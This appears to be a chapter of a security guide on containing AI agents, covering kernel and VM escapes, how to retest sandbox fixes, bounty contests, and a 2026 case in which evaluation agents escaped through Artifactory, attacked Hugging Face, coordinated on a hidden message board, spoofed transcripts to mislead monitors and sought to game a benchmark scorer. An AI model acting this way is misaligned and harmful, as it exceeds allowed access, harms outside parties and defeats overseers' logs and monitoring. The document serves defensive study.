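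OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (4 November 2026) describes a system of AI agents that searches the Linux kernel for flaws that let an ordinary user become root. In one run, which cost about $1.2 million, the system validated 948 such flaws and wrote a candidate patch for each. Leong (2026) explains the stages in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*. Scout agents picked out promising parts of the code, and analysts flagged suspicious logic. Other agents reproduced the flaws in isolated virtual machines, then tried to exploit them against the kernel's modern defences.

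Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that an October run started with 2,308 possible flaws, reproduced 1,724 and produced 1,169 working exploits. These covered 948 distinct flaws, at an average cost of $1,279 per flaw. The test machines ran a standard Linux distribution with its protections on. A July run with an older model had found 166 such flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The October run found over five times as many, even though the kernel had received three more months of fixes.

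OpenAI tested ordinary user accounts on a virtual machine, so the 948 flaws it found are not necessarily ways out of a container. Containers share the host's kernel, but a well-configured one blocks many of the kernel functions that such an account can use. If only one flaw in twenty could be exploited from inside a hardened container, that would still leave 47, at about $25,500 each if the total cost stayed the same. An attacker needs only one, and can use it against every host with the same kernel and settings.

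Patching doesn't remove the problem quickly. Radar Digital reports that only 61 of the 948 flaws had fixes in the kernel after ten days of running and analysis, although Leong writes that OpenAI "found and fixed" them. Another 43 had patches in preparation and 299 were under public discussion. Once a fix is in the kernel, it still has to reach the Linux distributions and then the machines that run agents.

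SecurityWeek reported that in July 2026 some of OpenAI's own agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape a container and gain root on the host machine.

However, Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), an article sponsored by the security company Escape, reports that agents got out of misconfigured containers but that hardened ones held in all tests. This supports fixing the configuration first, since that takes far less work than moving to another layer. But OpenAI's two runs show that results can change a lot in three months.

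If a maker claims its sandbox can contain hostile code, and its customers share a kernel, it should probably stop relying on ordinary containers as the boundary. When an earlier kernel flaw called Copy Fail became public, Bugcrowd listed AI code sandboxes among the systems at highest risk and recommended moving them to gVisor or microVMs. It listed gVisor and Firecracker, a program for running microVMs, as unaffected. A developer who runs an agent on a machine that holds nothing valuable has less reason to do the extra work, and can reasonably choose a hardened container and install updates promptly.

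An ordinary virtual machine may not be enough either. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a security engineer told an agent running GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of the kind of virtual machine he normally used. He counts three escapes, although the first attempt crashed the host before it succeeded. For the second, the agent combined a known flaw in a networking library with a bug that nobody had labelled as a security problem. After he rebuilt the software from the latest source, the agent found three unknown flaws, combined them with one that his distribution hadn't patched, and escaped again.

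The same agent crashed a host running Firecracker but didn't escape. Firecracker imitates far fewer hardware devices than a general-purpose virtual machine, which leaves less code to attack. The test covered one engineer's computer, with an old Linux distribution and some processor protections switched off, so it is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed elsewhere. It does show that the choice of virtual machine and the speed of updates both matter. Trail of Bits also recommends limiting how long an agent can run and giving it a fresh environment each time.

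MicroVMs still depend on the host's kernel for some of their work. In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo, whose team found the kernel flaw in Vercel's contest, traces it to Linux networking code on the host, outside the software that runs the virtual machines. Flaws in the kernel inside the virtual machine can matter too, as SharedRoot showed.

A microVM also would not have prevented the settings-file flaw if the user had shared the project folder with it. In Docker's product, a planted settings file would reach the host as soon as the agent wrote it, and Claude Code would apply it the next time the developer started Claude Code on the host.

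## Checking that the fix holds

OpenClaw's maintainers patched the same command filter three times in three days. Each patch presumably stopped the trace it was written for, so replaying that trace would have made each one look like a success. A more thorough check has six steps. The maker turns the trace into a permanent test, confirms that the test fails on the old version and passes on the new one, and searches for variants of the same false assumption. It then checks that ordinary work still runs, asks the reporter to try again, and invites new attackers who know about the fix. The easier steps come first so that outsiders don't spend time on mistakes that a test would have caught.

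### A test that fails on the old version

The engineer first shortens the trace by removing one step at a time and keeping only the steps needed to reproduce the failure. The ExampleBox report is already short, so the engineer can automate its steps as written. The test passes if the canary file in `notes` still contains the word "unchanged" after the last step.

The engineer then runs the test on both versions. If it passes on the old one, it isn't testing the reported flaw. It can also pass on the new version for the wrong reason. For example, if the new release renames the file-editing tool, the recorded call produces an error, the canary stays "unchanged", and the test passes although the sandbox never had to block anything. To catch this, the test should also make a permitted edit, such as one in the project folder, and fail if that edit doesn't go through.

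### How many clean runs are enough

Some failures happen only when the model chooses a particular action. Suppose an agent crossed the boundary in 6 of 40 reruns before a fix and in none of 40 afterwards. The fix probably helped, because if it had no effect, all six failures would fall in the first batch only about 1.3% of the time.

The fix may not have helped enough, though. Like failed attacks, clean runs only put an upper bound on the failure rate, and after 40 of them the 95% confidence bound is still about 7%. At that rate, a service that runs 1,000 such tasks a night would have about 70 breaches a night. The maker needs 299 clean runs to bring the bound down to 1%.

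The reruns may also be clean for reasons unrelated to the fix. The model may have found another way to do the task, or its provider may have updated it between the two batches. The engineer should check the logs for runs in which the agent attempted the forbidden action and the sandbox blocked it. If that happened in five of the 40 runs, only those five tested the fix. If it never happened, the reruns provide no evidence about the fix.

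A replay avoids this problem because it leaves out the model. If the recorded tool calls cross the boundary every time on the old version, and the sandbox refuses them every time on a version that differs only in the fix, the fix blocks that route. Ten replays on each version are plenty, and most of them serve to reveal any hidden randomness. The 299 reruns measure how often this model gets out when given this task, so a claim about hostile code depends on the replay.

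Failures that depend on timing are harder to replay. If hostile code has to change a link in the instant between a check and a write, the replay may miss that instant even on the old version. An engineer can often make the failure repeatable by adding a pause at that point in a test build. If that doesn't work, the number of runs matters again.

### Searching for variants

The reported trace is one example of a false assumption, and the engineer now has to look for others. For ExampleBox, a few more tests show the difference between the point fix, which reloads only the list of writable folders, and the class fix, which saves no permissions with a session:

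| Test | Old version | Point fix | Class fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a folder while the session is paused, resume, edit a file there | Allowed (wrong) | Refused | Refused |
| Remove a website from the network allowlist while the session is paused, resume, contact it | Allowed (wrong) | Allowed (wrong) | Refused |
| Add a folder while the session is paused, resume, edit a file there | Refused (wrong) | Allowed | Allowed |
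| Change nothing, resume, edit a project file | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Remove a folder while the session is running, edit a file there | Allowed (wrong) | Allowed (wrong) | Allowed (wrong) |

The last test fails on every version because a running session never rereads its settings. The variant search revealed that the maker has to either change that too or state that new settings take effect only when a session starts or resumes.

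Flaws in other products are a good source of ideas for variants, and OpenClaw has published an unusually large number of advisories about its own. For *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all 602 published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. For each, they looked up the code change that fixed the flaw and took the version just before it as the vulnerable one. They couldn't find the change for 130 advisories, and another 26 had no code in a language their tools could scan. The remaining 446, each with a snapshot of the vulnerable files, make up a benchmark called OpenClawBench.

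OpenClawBench records the vulnerable files, the files the fix changed, the type of weakness, the severity and the date, but it contains no tests to run. To make a regression test (which checks that an old flaw hasn't returned), an engineer would have to rebuild OpenClaw as it was before the fix, write the steps that trigger the flaw, and confirm that they work on the old version and fail on the fixed one. A maker of a different agent can't reuse the code but can check their own agent for the same mistaken assumptions. Fifteen of the cases involve following symbolic links, as one of the Claude Code flaws did, and 16 involve incomplete lists of forbidden things.

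Zhang and colleagues used the 229 older cases to write search rules for code scanners, then tested them on the 217 cases published from 1 April onwards. Semgrep, a widely used scanner, detected 21.7% of the newer flaws with its standard rules and 66.8% with the new ones added. A second scanner, CodeQL, went from 13.8% to 75.1%. Semgrep detected 13 of the 15 symbolic link flaws, up from none. Even with the new rules, neither scanner detected more than half of the incomplete lists, which isn't surprising because a scanner can't easily tell what a list should have contained.

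These detection rates are generous, because they count a flaw as detected if the scanner flagged anything in a file that the fix later changed. When the researchers ran the rules on OpenClaw's current code and checked 50 of the warnings by hand, only six were real problems. An engineer would therefore read about eight warnings to find one flaw. That seems reasonable after a confirmed failure, when the engineer is looking for one kind of mistake, but it's too much for a check that runs on every code change.

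PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security testing, argues that AI security work should follow the same steps: start from old flaws, find new variants, write patches that maintainers accept, and add tests that stay with the project.

### Twenty ways past one firewall

Vercel went through this cycle repeatedly in late 2025, though it was defending a web firewall, not an agent sandbox. React2Shell, a flaw in React Server Components, which many websites use, let outsiders run their own code on a website's server. Vercel tried to recognise and block the attack at its firewall until customers had updated their sites. Within days of the announcement, researchers studying the same code found two more flaws that needed separate patches.

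Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* describes how the company paid $50,000 for each distinct way past the firewall. It received 156 reports from 116 researchers, validated 38, and paid $1 million for 20 techniques. For each finding, engineers reproduced the bypass, turned it into a test, changed the firewall's rules and deployed the change worldwide. They shipped 20 updates in the first 48 hours, and the average response time fell from two hours to 30 minutes. AI models helped work out the exact conditions a report depended on. The tests now run automatically whenever anyone changes that part of the firewall, so a later update is unlikely to reopen one of these holes unnoticed.

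A fix can pass a test for the reported trace and still fail against a variant. One bypass worked against any firewall that decoded a request a fixed number of times before inspecting it, because an attacker could always add another layer of encoding. Decoding once more would have made the new test pass, but a request with one more layer would still have got through. Vercel instead made the firewall keep decoding until there was nothing left to decode.

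Lachlan Davidson, who had discovered React2Shell, found that bypass with a research partner. A reporter already understands the flaw and has a working setup, so a second attempt takes little extra work. The maker should ask the reporter to try to get around the fix, since repeating the original trace would duplicate the maker's own test. It should also pay for a successful second attempt, as Vercel did.

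Vercel also added a second defence inside its customers' applications, which blocks the step where the attack starts running code. It expected no legitimate application to use that step, and when it tried the change on real traffic before relying on it, it found none that did. A fix to an agent sandbox needs a similar trial, with tasks such as installing a package, running a test suite and committing code. The stand-in files in Anthropic's sandbox library blocked what they were meant to block, but they also broke Git. A single ordinary commit would have revealed the problem. Because agents vary from run to run, the maker should compare how many tasks they finish before and after the fix. It should also check that the fix doesn't add many permission prompts.

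The second defence, which covers 96% of the traffic on Vercel, also alerts the security team each time it blocks something, so the team learns when a real attack has got past the firewall. Vercel calls the firewall "highly effective" based on these alerts, but doesn't say how many there were. An attack that avoided the blocked step would not trigger an alert, though Vercel says nobody has found one. A sandbox maker could set up a similar alert by putting a canary credential on the host, which the agent shouldn't be able to reach, and watching for attempts to use it.

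### Monty before and after its fix

Pydantic, which makes tools for Python programmers, has run a public contest on an agent sandbox called Monty both before and after a fix. Monty is an interpreter (a program that runs code) for a limited version of Python. An application can use it to run AI-written code without setting up a container, and the code can reach only the functions that the application gives it. *Hack Monty* (Colvin, 2026) offered $5,000 on 20 April to anyone who could read one of two secrets on a server protected only by Monty.

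It took less than 48 hours. *Hack Monty* (Hewitt, 2026), a postmortem published on 7 May, traces the escape to a small part of Monty that works without the usual memory checks of Rust, the language Monty is written in. That part was safe only if Monty's garbage collector, which clears away unused data, never removed data still in use. The developers had documented the safety conditions and tested the code, but hadn't allowed for mistakes in the garbage collector.

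Pydantic changed the garbage collector so that it keeps everything the unchecked code currently relies on, then reviewed the rest of the unchecked code for similar problems. This is more than a point fix but less than a full class fix, because a developer adding new code could still forget to tell the collector what to keep. Pydantic acknowledged this in the postmortem and said it was looking for a design that would rule the mistake out.

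It also calls finding only one such issue in more than a million attacks "a testament to the design choices". That's weak evidence, because the full prize went to the first person to read the secret, so other participants had little reason to look for another route once someone had won. The requests also came from about 650 internet addresses, so they weren't a million independent attempts.

The second round began on 30 May with twice the money, which Pydantic raised together with Prefect and Hugging Face, two companies that use Monty. Pydantic's *Hack Monty 2* advised participants to read the postmortem before they started. This is a good way to test a fix, because people who know what went wrong can look for a variant straight away. It could also lead everyone to search the same part of the program, so a maker that can afford two groups of attackers should give the postmortem to only one.

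Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports that no participant read either secret or earned a bounty in the second round, which lasted until August, though some reported crashes and problems with resource limits. Given how quickly the first round ended, this is decent evidence that the fix stopped the original route and its more obvious variants. It doesn't support a numerical bound, because Pydantic published the number of requests only for the first round. Before the second round, Pydantic rightly cautioned that "we're not claiming Monty is now bug-free".

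The result also applies only to Monty as it was during that round. Pydantic has since moved Monty into a separate process so that a crash no longer takes down the application, and has built a network service for running Monty on another machine. A third round, in August, offered up to $20,000 for attacks on the new service. Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes*, the product page for its hosted version, reports that this round took place but doesn't give the outcome. By 24 November, Pydantic (2026) had labelled version 1.7.0 stable, but acknowledged that a Monty process "can never be made fully crash-proof" against hostile input.

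The first round also produced a false alarm. A flaw in the contest's imitation file system let participants leave files for one another. Someone put a file where the secret was supposed to be, and several others read it and thought they had won. Pydantic paid $300 to the first person to identify the flaw. A canary is good evidence only if an attacker couldn't have written it, so the maker should use a new random value for each retest and keep it private.

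### Estimating what everyone missed

If two teams attack the same version separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 4 flaws appear in both sets. The second team found 4 of the first team's 12, or a third. If it also found a third of all the flaws in the sandbox, its 10 findings imply a total of 30. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap (here, 12 × 10 / 4). The teams found 18 different flaws between them, which leaves about 12 that neither found.

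The estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. One more shared flaw would have lowered it to 24, and one fewer would have raised it to 40. The two sides also have to agree on what counts as the same flaw. Counting each false assumption as one flaw works better than counting each trace, because one mistake can produce many traces.

The bigger problem is that the formula assumes the teams search independently. Suppose the sandbox has 60 flaws, but both teams use the same AI tool, which can detect only 30 of them. If the teams search those 30 independently, one might well find 12 and the other 10, with 4 in common, and the formula would give a total of 30. That estimate covers only the flaws the tool can detect and misses the other 30.

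The error gets worse if the tool also leads both teams to the same places. With 8 flaws in common instead of 4, the estimate falls to 15. The teams would have found 14 different flaws, so the maker might conclude that only one was left. This is a realistic risk because maintainers such as curl's already see several people run the same tools and report the same flaw. The maker should choose teams that work differently, for example one that relies on an AI system and one that reads code by hand. Even then, some flaws are easier for everyone to find, so the estimate is usually best treated as a minimum.

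Repairing a sandbox during the search makes the estimate of its total flaws too high, because it reduces the overlap between the two teams' findings. Vercel, for example, closed each bypass within hours, so later participants couldn't find it again. Both teams should therefore work on a frozen copy of the sandbox.

Makers can do this kind of analysis only if they record duplicates, as the organisers of Pwn2Own do. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) marks an entry as a "collision" if it uses a flaw that was already known, such as one of the two flaws that a team used against Red Hat Linux.

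If Vercel's 38 valid reports each described one of the 20 techniques, some techniques must have been reported more than once. A standard estimate of the chance that the next valid report describes something new is the number of techniques reported exactly once divided by the total number of valid reports. Vercel's published totals are consistent with anywhere from 2 to 19 such techniques, so the estimate could be as low as 5% or as high as 50%. If a maker published how many people reported each flaw, readers could judge whether the search was nearly finished.

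### When AI agents write the patch

AI agents increasingly help to write the fixes too. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, searched the code changes cited in security advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026. They found signs of coding agents in 469 advisories. In 448, the change credited an AI agent or AI assistance, most often Claude. In the other 21, it only added instructions or settings for an agent. They excluded 29 more because "Devin" was a person's name in those cases, not the coding agent.

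These 469 are a small but quickly growing share of the total. They made up 1.0% of the advisories published in 2025 and 4.1% of those in 2026, with monthly shares of 6.4% to 9.9% from July to September. The flaws were about as severe as those in other advisories from the same months, so developers aren't limiting agents to trivial repairs. The real share could be higher, since credits can disappear when maintainers combine several changes into one. But some of the changes may have been tests or copies of a fix for older versions, rather than the fix itself.

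Segal and colleagues didn't measure whether the patches worked, so we can't tell from their figures whether agents write better or worse fixes than people do. Using agents also creates a problem for checking a fix, similar to the one with overlap. If the same model writes the patch, the test and the list of variants, a single misunderstanding of the flaw can affect all three, and every test will pass. The maker can reduce this risk by writing the first test from the reporter's trace before anyone starts on the patch, and by giving the variant search to a person or a different model.

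## Evaluation agents that reached real systems in 2026

AI companies measure how well a model can attack computers by giving it practice targets inside a sandbox. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing this way escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's public account of the break-in was a failure report about OpenAI's test environment, although neither company knew that when Hugging Face published it.

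Engineers can usually repeat a reported failure until the cause is clear, but repeating this one would have meant attacking Hugging Face again. Both companies therefore had to work from logs, and neither had all of them.

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent is given a program with a specified flaw and must write a working attack. The agent proves its success by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software through Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI ran internally. Artifactory could reach the internet, and the agents got out by making it fetch things other than packages.

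### Who noticed first

Published accounts give different dates for some events. The dates below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and Hugging Face's publications.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents first use Artifactory to reach the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. OpenAI's responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
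| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI takes it offline |
| 6 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt Artifactory online and reports a flaw to JFrog |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents extract data from Hugging Face, then run commands on its servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
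| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert reveals an attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI starts shutting down ExploitGym |
| 20 July | The two companies find that they are investigating the same agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an alert system that uses a language model to separate real signals from noise connected several signs of the attack. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend caused some delay.

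On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent system had attacked it. It didn't know which model was behind the attack, so it told the public and the police rather than a particular developer. OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer.

The companies connected the two attacks by accident. While investigating the attack on its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved to an outside storage account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account.

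OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public account that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but a reader could easily think it also covers the Hugging Face intrusion, which had ended almost six days before the alert.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages in Artifactory and reaching the internet without permission. The staff who responded to an alert on 27 June knew that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and move through the network, but the on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to stop. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, which may be why the alert didn't worry them. Better detection wouldn't have helped that day, because the alert had worked.

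When another organisation reports an attack by an unidentified agent, a company that runs cyber evaluations should search its own outbound logs for that organisation's name the same day. OpenAI's agents had been requesting Hugging Face material through Artifactory since 8 July, so a search on 16 July might have revealed the connection four days earlier. The attacked organisation can help by privately sending AI companies the addresses and account names it has found.

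The start of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's first contact with the company are easy to misdate. Hugging Face's record of the attack starts on 9 July, but the first actions in it took place on a server rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. The agents had taken over that server and used it as a base. The first data left Hugging Face on 11 July at 04:38. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a conference talk by OpenAI, dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, while OpenAI's later written report dates it to 17 July.

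### The other injured parties

The attack also affected outsiders other than Hugging Face, none of whom had agreed to a test. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI reported that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack. They used one account as a relay and one for storage, and only read from the other two. The agents also ran their own code on the Modal customer's server, although Modal confirmed that nobody had breached its platform.

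OpenAI therefore had to send reports as well as receive one, notifying the service owners and telling JFrog about the flaws its agents had found. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, found that the release notes for one version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with eight CVE numbers.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why the US wasn't charging OpenAI under its main anti-hacking law. He compared the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from a lab. A reader replied that prosecutors would struggle to prove intent. A company in OpenAI's position should still expect its logs to become legal evidence, so from the first hour it should restrict who can change them.

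### Rebuilding the attack from two sets of logs

Hugging Face's most useful record of the intrusion was a partial set of the agents' command logs, which its engineers recovered from the Modal customer's server while stopping the attack. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs the attack from these logs. The passages that Schneier quotes describe about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, or roughly one every 22 seconds. The engineers matched these actions to records from Hugging Face's own machines, which showed what each command had reached. The total includes only the actions they could recover, so it is a minimum.

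The two companies' records are fairly consistent. OpenAI's earliest entry about the Modal customer's server is from 03:32 on 9 July, about an hour after the first action Hugging Face recovered. A gap of several days would have suggested that one company was missing a large part of the attack.

Nobody could read that many actions by hand, so Hugging Face used language models. It first tried commercial models over the internet, but their safety filters refused the work because the logs were full of attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. That seems sensible for anyone who expects to receive traces of agent attacks, since a refusal during an intrusion wastes hours.

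Command logs still leave gaps in an account of the damage. Two published quotations from Hugging Face's timeline describe the customer data differently. The version skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* calls the data a set of benchmark solutions stored in five datasets. Schneier's version describes five datasets whose names and files "suggest a connection" to the benchmarks. The second wording makes a weaker claim and is probably better, because a file's name doesn't prove what it contains.

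OpenAI had the agents' recorded reasoning, which Hugging Face lacked. It let in two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another on an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

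METR found from the agents' reasoning that they went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. They believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the message board. Hugging Face had inferred from their actions that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI's first account gave the same motive.

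A redesign that hid the solutions better would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack. Fixing the benchmark's broken tasks might have done more. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

### When the trace itself may be false

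Replaying a trace is reliable only if the trace records what happened. In this incident, some agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it studied. In one of them, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". All the examples METR found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out larger changes that were harder to see.

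This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's technical report, which states that none of the attempts OpenAI saw to manipulate tool-call records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. OpenAI may have been describing different attempts or different logs. For the transcripts METR was given, METR's account is more convincing because it includes a specific altered output.

A maker should compare every transcript with a record the agent couldn't write to, such as network traffic logged outside the sandbox. Hugging Face's logs provide only a partial check, because the agents also had administrator access to some of its machines. On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's systems also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A maker should therefore copy its logs to a place where even an administrator of the test environment can't change them.

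OpenAI rightly preserved the compromised Artifactory's storage on 5 July before rebuilding the service, but it was less careful about what agents left behind in the rebuilt one. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material and code from the earlier attack in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read, and used them to regain administrator control. Evidence from an incident should be kept where other agents can't find it.

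METR's investigation has limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, though METR says it disclosed every important removal. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and it missed some of the altered ones. Until their third visit, the investigators also thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project rather than an agent's name. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about the text.

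METR didn't examine how OpenAI detected the incident or whether the planned repairs would work. Much of the account of the missed alerts therefore rests on OpenAI's word, although OpenAI had little reason to invent embarrassing facts about itself. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected to OpenAI's terms and asked for the kind of access that US air crash investigators have. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

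### More than a misconfiguration

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, all had incidents with their agents in 2026, and Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, described a misunderstanding about internet access. A misunderstanding about whether a test environment is online can fairly be called a mere misconfiguration, as all these cases often are. The people involved can prevent it by writing down the intended setting and checking before the run that code in the sandbox can't reach a canary server outside.

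The summary doesn't fit the OpenAI case, in which several kinds of fault played a part:

| What the agents gained | Assumption that failed | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| A way to send each other messages | Agents in separate sandboxes can't communicate | Design: they all shared one Artifactory |
| Administrator control of Artifactory in June | Artifactory renews only genuine credentials | Previously unknown flaw in Artifactory |
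| Internet access in July | Artifactory fetches only software packages | Another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory |
| Control of a host machine at OpenAI on 19 July | The host's kernel keeps containers apart | Publicly known flaw that OpenAI hadn't patched |
| Control of OpenAI's wider research cluster on 19 July | Each service has only the permissions it needs | Misconfiguration |
| Access to Hugging Face accounts | Public datasets don't contain working credentials | Mistakes by users |
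| Control of Hugging Face servers | Processing a dataset can't run code hidden in its settings | Flaw in Hugging Face's software |

No review of OpenAI's settings would have found the unknown flaws in Artifactory. But the agents in the first row used credentials OpenAI had given them to communicate through Artifactory. This required no flaw, because Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users from seeing one another's activity.

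In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) calls the incident a design failure. He notes that OpenAI isolated the agents from one another and then gave them all a shared service with network access. Browser makers have long assumed that attackers will eventually break a sandbox, so they build further barriers behind it. Horatau is right that OpenAI's design depended too much on one program. His argument also explains why the flaws being unknown doesn't excuse OpenAI, since it was testing models' ability to find such flaws.

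The events of 9 July are the best evidence for his view. An agent broke out of its sandbox and gained administrator rights in the virtual machine around it. When the agent tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then went through Artifactory, which OpenAI had set those controls to allow.

### Counting runs that share what they learn

Anyone checking a repair can compare how often agents cross the boundary before and after it.

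Such a comparison requires the runs to be independent, and OpenAI's weren't. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers return private data. After a second agent reproduced it and posted the details on the message board, hundreds of others switched to the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them soon joined the attack.

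A thousand clean runs on 7 July would have been almost no help in predicting what the same models would do four days later, because earlier runs can affect later ones. The 3/*n* rule for failed attacks breaks down for the same reason. A maker should first make sure that no run can leave anything behind for another, including file names, cached packages and error messages, because otherwise a count of clean runs is weak evidence about the failure rate.

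### Two repairs in July

OpenAI repaired its test environment twice. On 5 and 6 July it removed the credential that all the agents shared, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and limited the requests that agents could make. At 12:56 on 6 July, three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed, so at that point the repair appeared to have worked.

The agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. They also started a new message board, writing messages in folder names because they could no longer use files as before. OpenAI had stopped the known traces but still relied on the assumption that hostile agents could safely share a service that had internet access.

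The second repair, from 20 July, was much more extensive. OpenAI first blocked all outbound traffic from the research environment and put every workload in a microVM. It disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts they had created, and then removed Artifactory from the environment. Removing Artifactory was probably more important than adding the microVMs, since the agent that gained control of a virtual machine on 9 July still needed Artifactory to get out.

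The permanent design has two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. High-risk workloads can't reach the internet even indirectly, except for stored copies of pages that a particular task needs. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. Together, these changes come close to fixing the whole class of failure. The weak point is probably the service that supplies the stored pages, which is again a shared program that hostile agents are allowed to contact.

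OpenAI also changed its rules for staff. Monitors that read the agents' reasoning and actions now page staff at any hour about the most severe signs of trouble. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, staff are expected to pause the activity. On 19 July, by comparison, about five and a half hours passed between the first alert and the start of the shutdown.

OpenAI states that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI used the incident to guide the system's design, so success on records from that incident is weak evidence that the system would catch the next one. The 30-minute rule may be more useful, since on 27 June staff had an alert and explained it correctly but let the run continue because nothing required them to stop it.

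Hugging Face closed the two routes into its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules on what can run in its clusters. In the part of its timeline that skybrian quotes, Hugging Face describes the individual weaknesses as familiar ones that a capable human could have exploited. It recommends short-lived credentials and narrower access, which would limit the damage from undiscovered flaws.

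These repairs are harder to test than usual because nobody can give the same task again to the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI has locked it away, and METR's investigators couldn't query it. OpenAI has built a new evaluation that measures how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around an ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and instructions OpenAI uses in its products.

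That's a large improvement in behaviour, but it doesn't support a claim that the agents are contained. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack, and a single agent found the way into Hugging Face. To check containment, OpenAI can test each barrier separately by giving a script full control of everything inside it and seeing whether the script can reach a canary on the other side.

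## Publishing the fix and narrowing the claim

Once a fix passes retesting, the maker still has to tell the people who relied on the old version about the flaw, because installing the update won't show them whether anyone exploited it. The maker also has to correct its containment claim, which the reported failure proved false.

### What users need from an advisory

An advisory is a public notice of a flaw, the versions it affects and the fix. Its readers mainly want to know whether the flaw affected them and, if so, whether anything happened. For that they need the affected versions and settings, the period of exposure, and a way to check for harm. They also need to know which promise failed, because they may have relied on it for something the maker never thought of. A technical label such as "improper session handling" doesn't tell them which promise failed.

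The period of exposure matters separately from the version numbers because few people remember which version they were running in March, but they can look up what they were working on then and which passwords were on the machine. A user also stays exposed until they install the fix, even if the maker released it earlier.

For ExampleBox, the invented product whose resumed sessions kept old permissions, an advisory might look like this:

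| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | ExampleBox 2.3.0 to 2.4.1. Version 2.4.2 fixes the flaw |
| Affected settings | Any, if you removed a folder or website from a permitted list during a pause and then resumed the session |
| Period of exposure | From 4 March 2026 until you installed version 2.4.2, which came out on 9 June |
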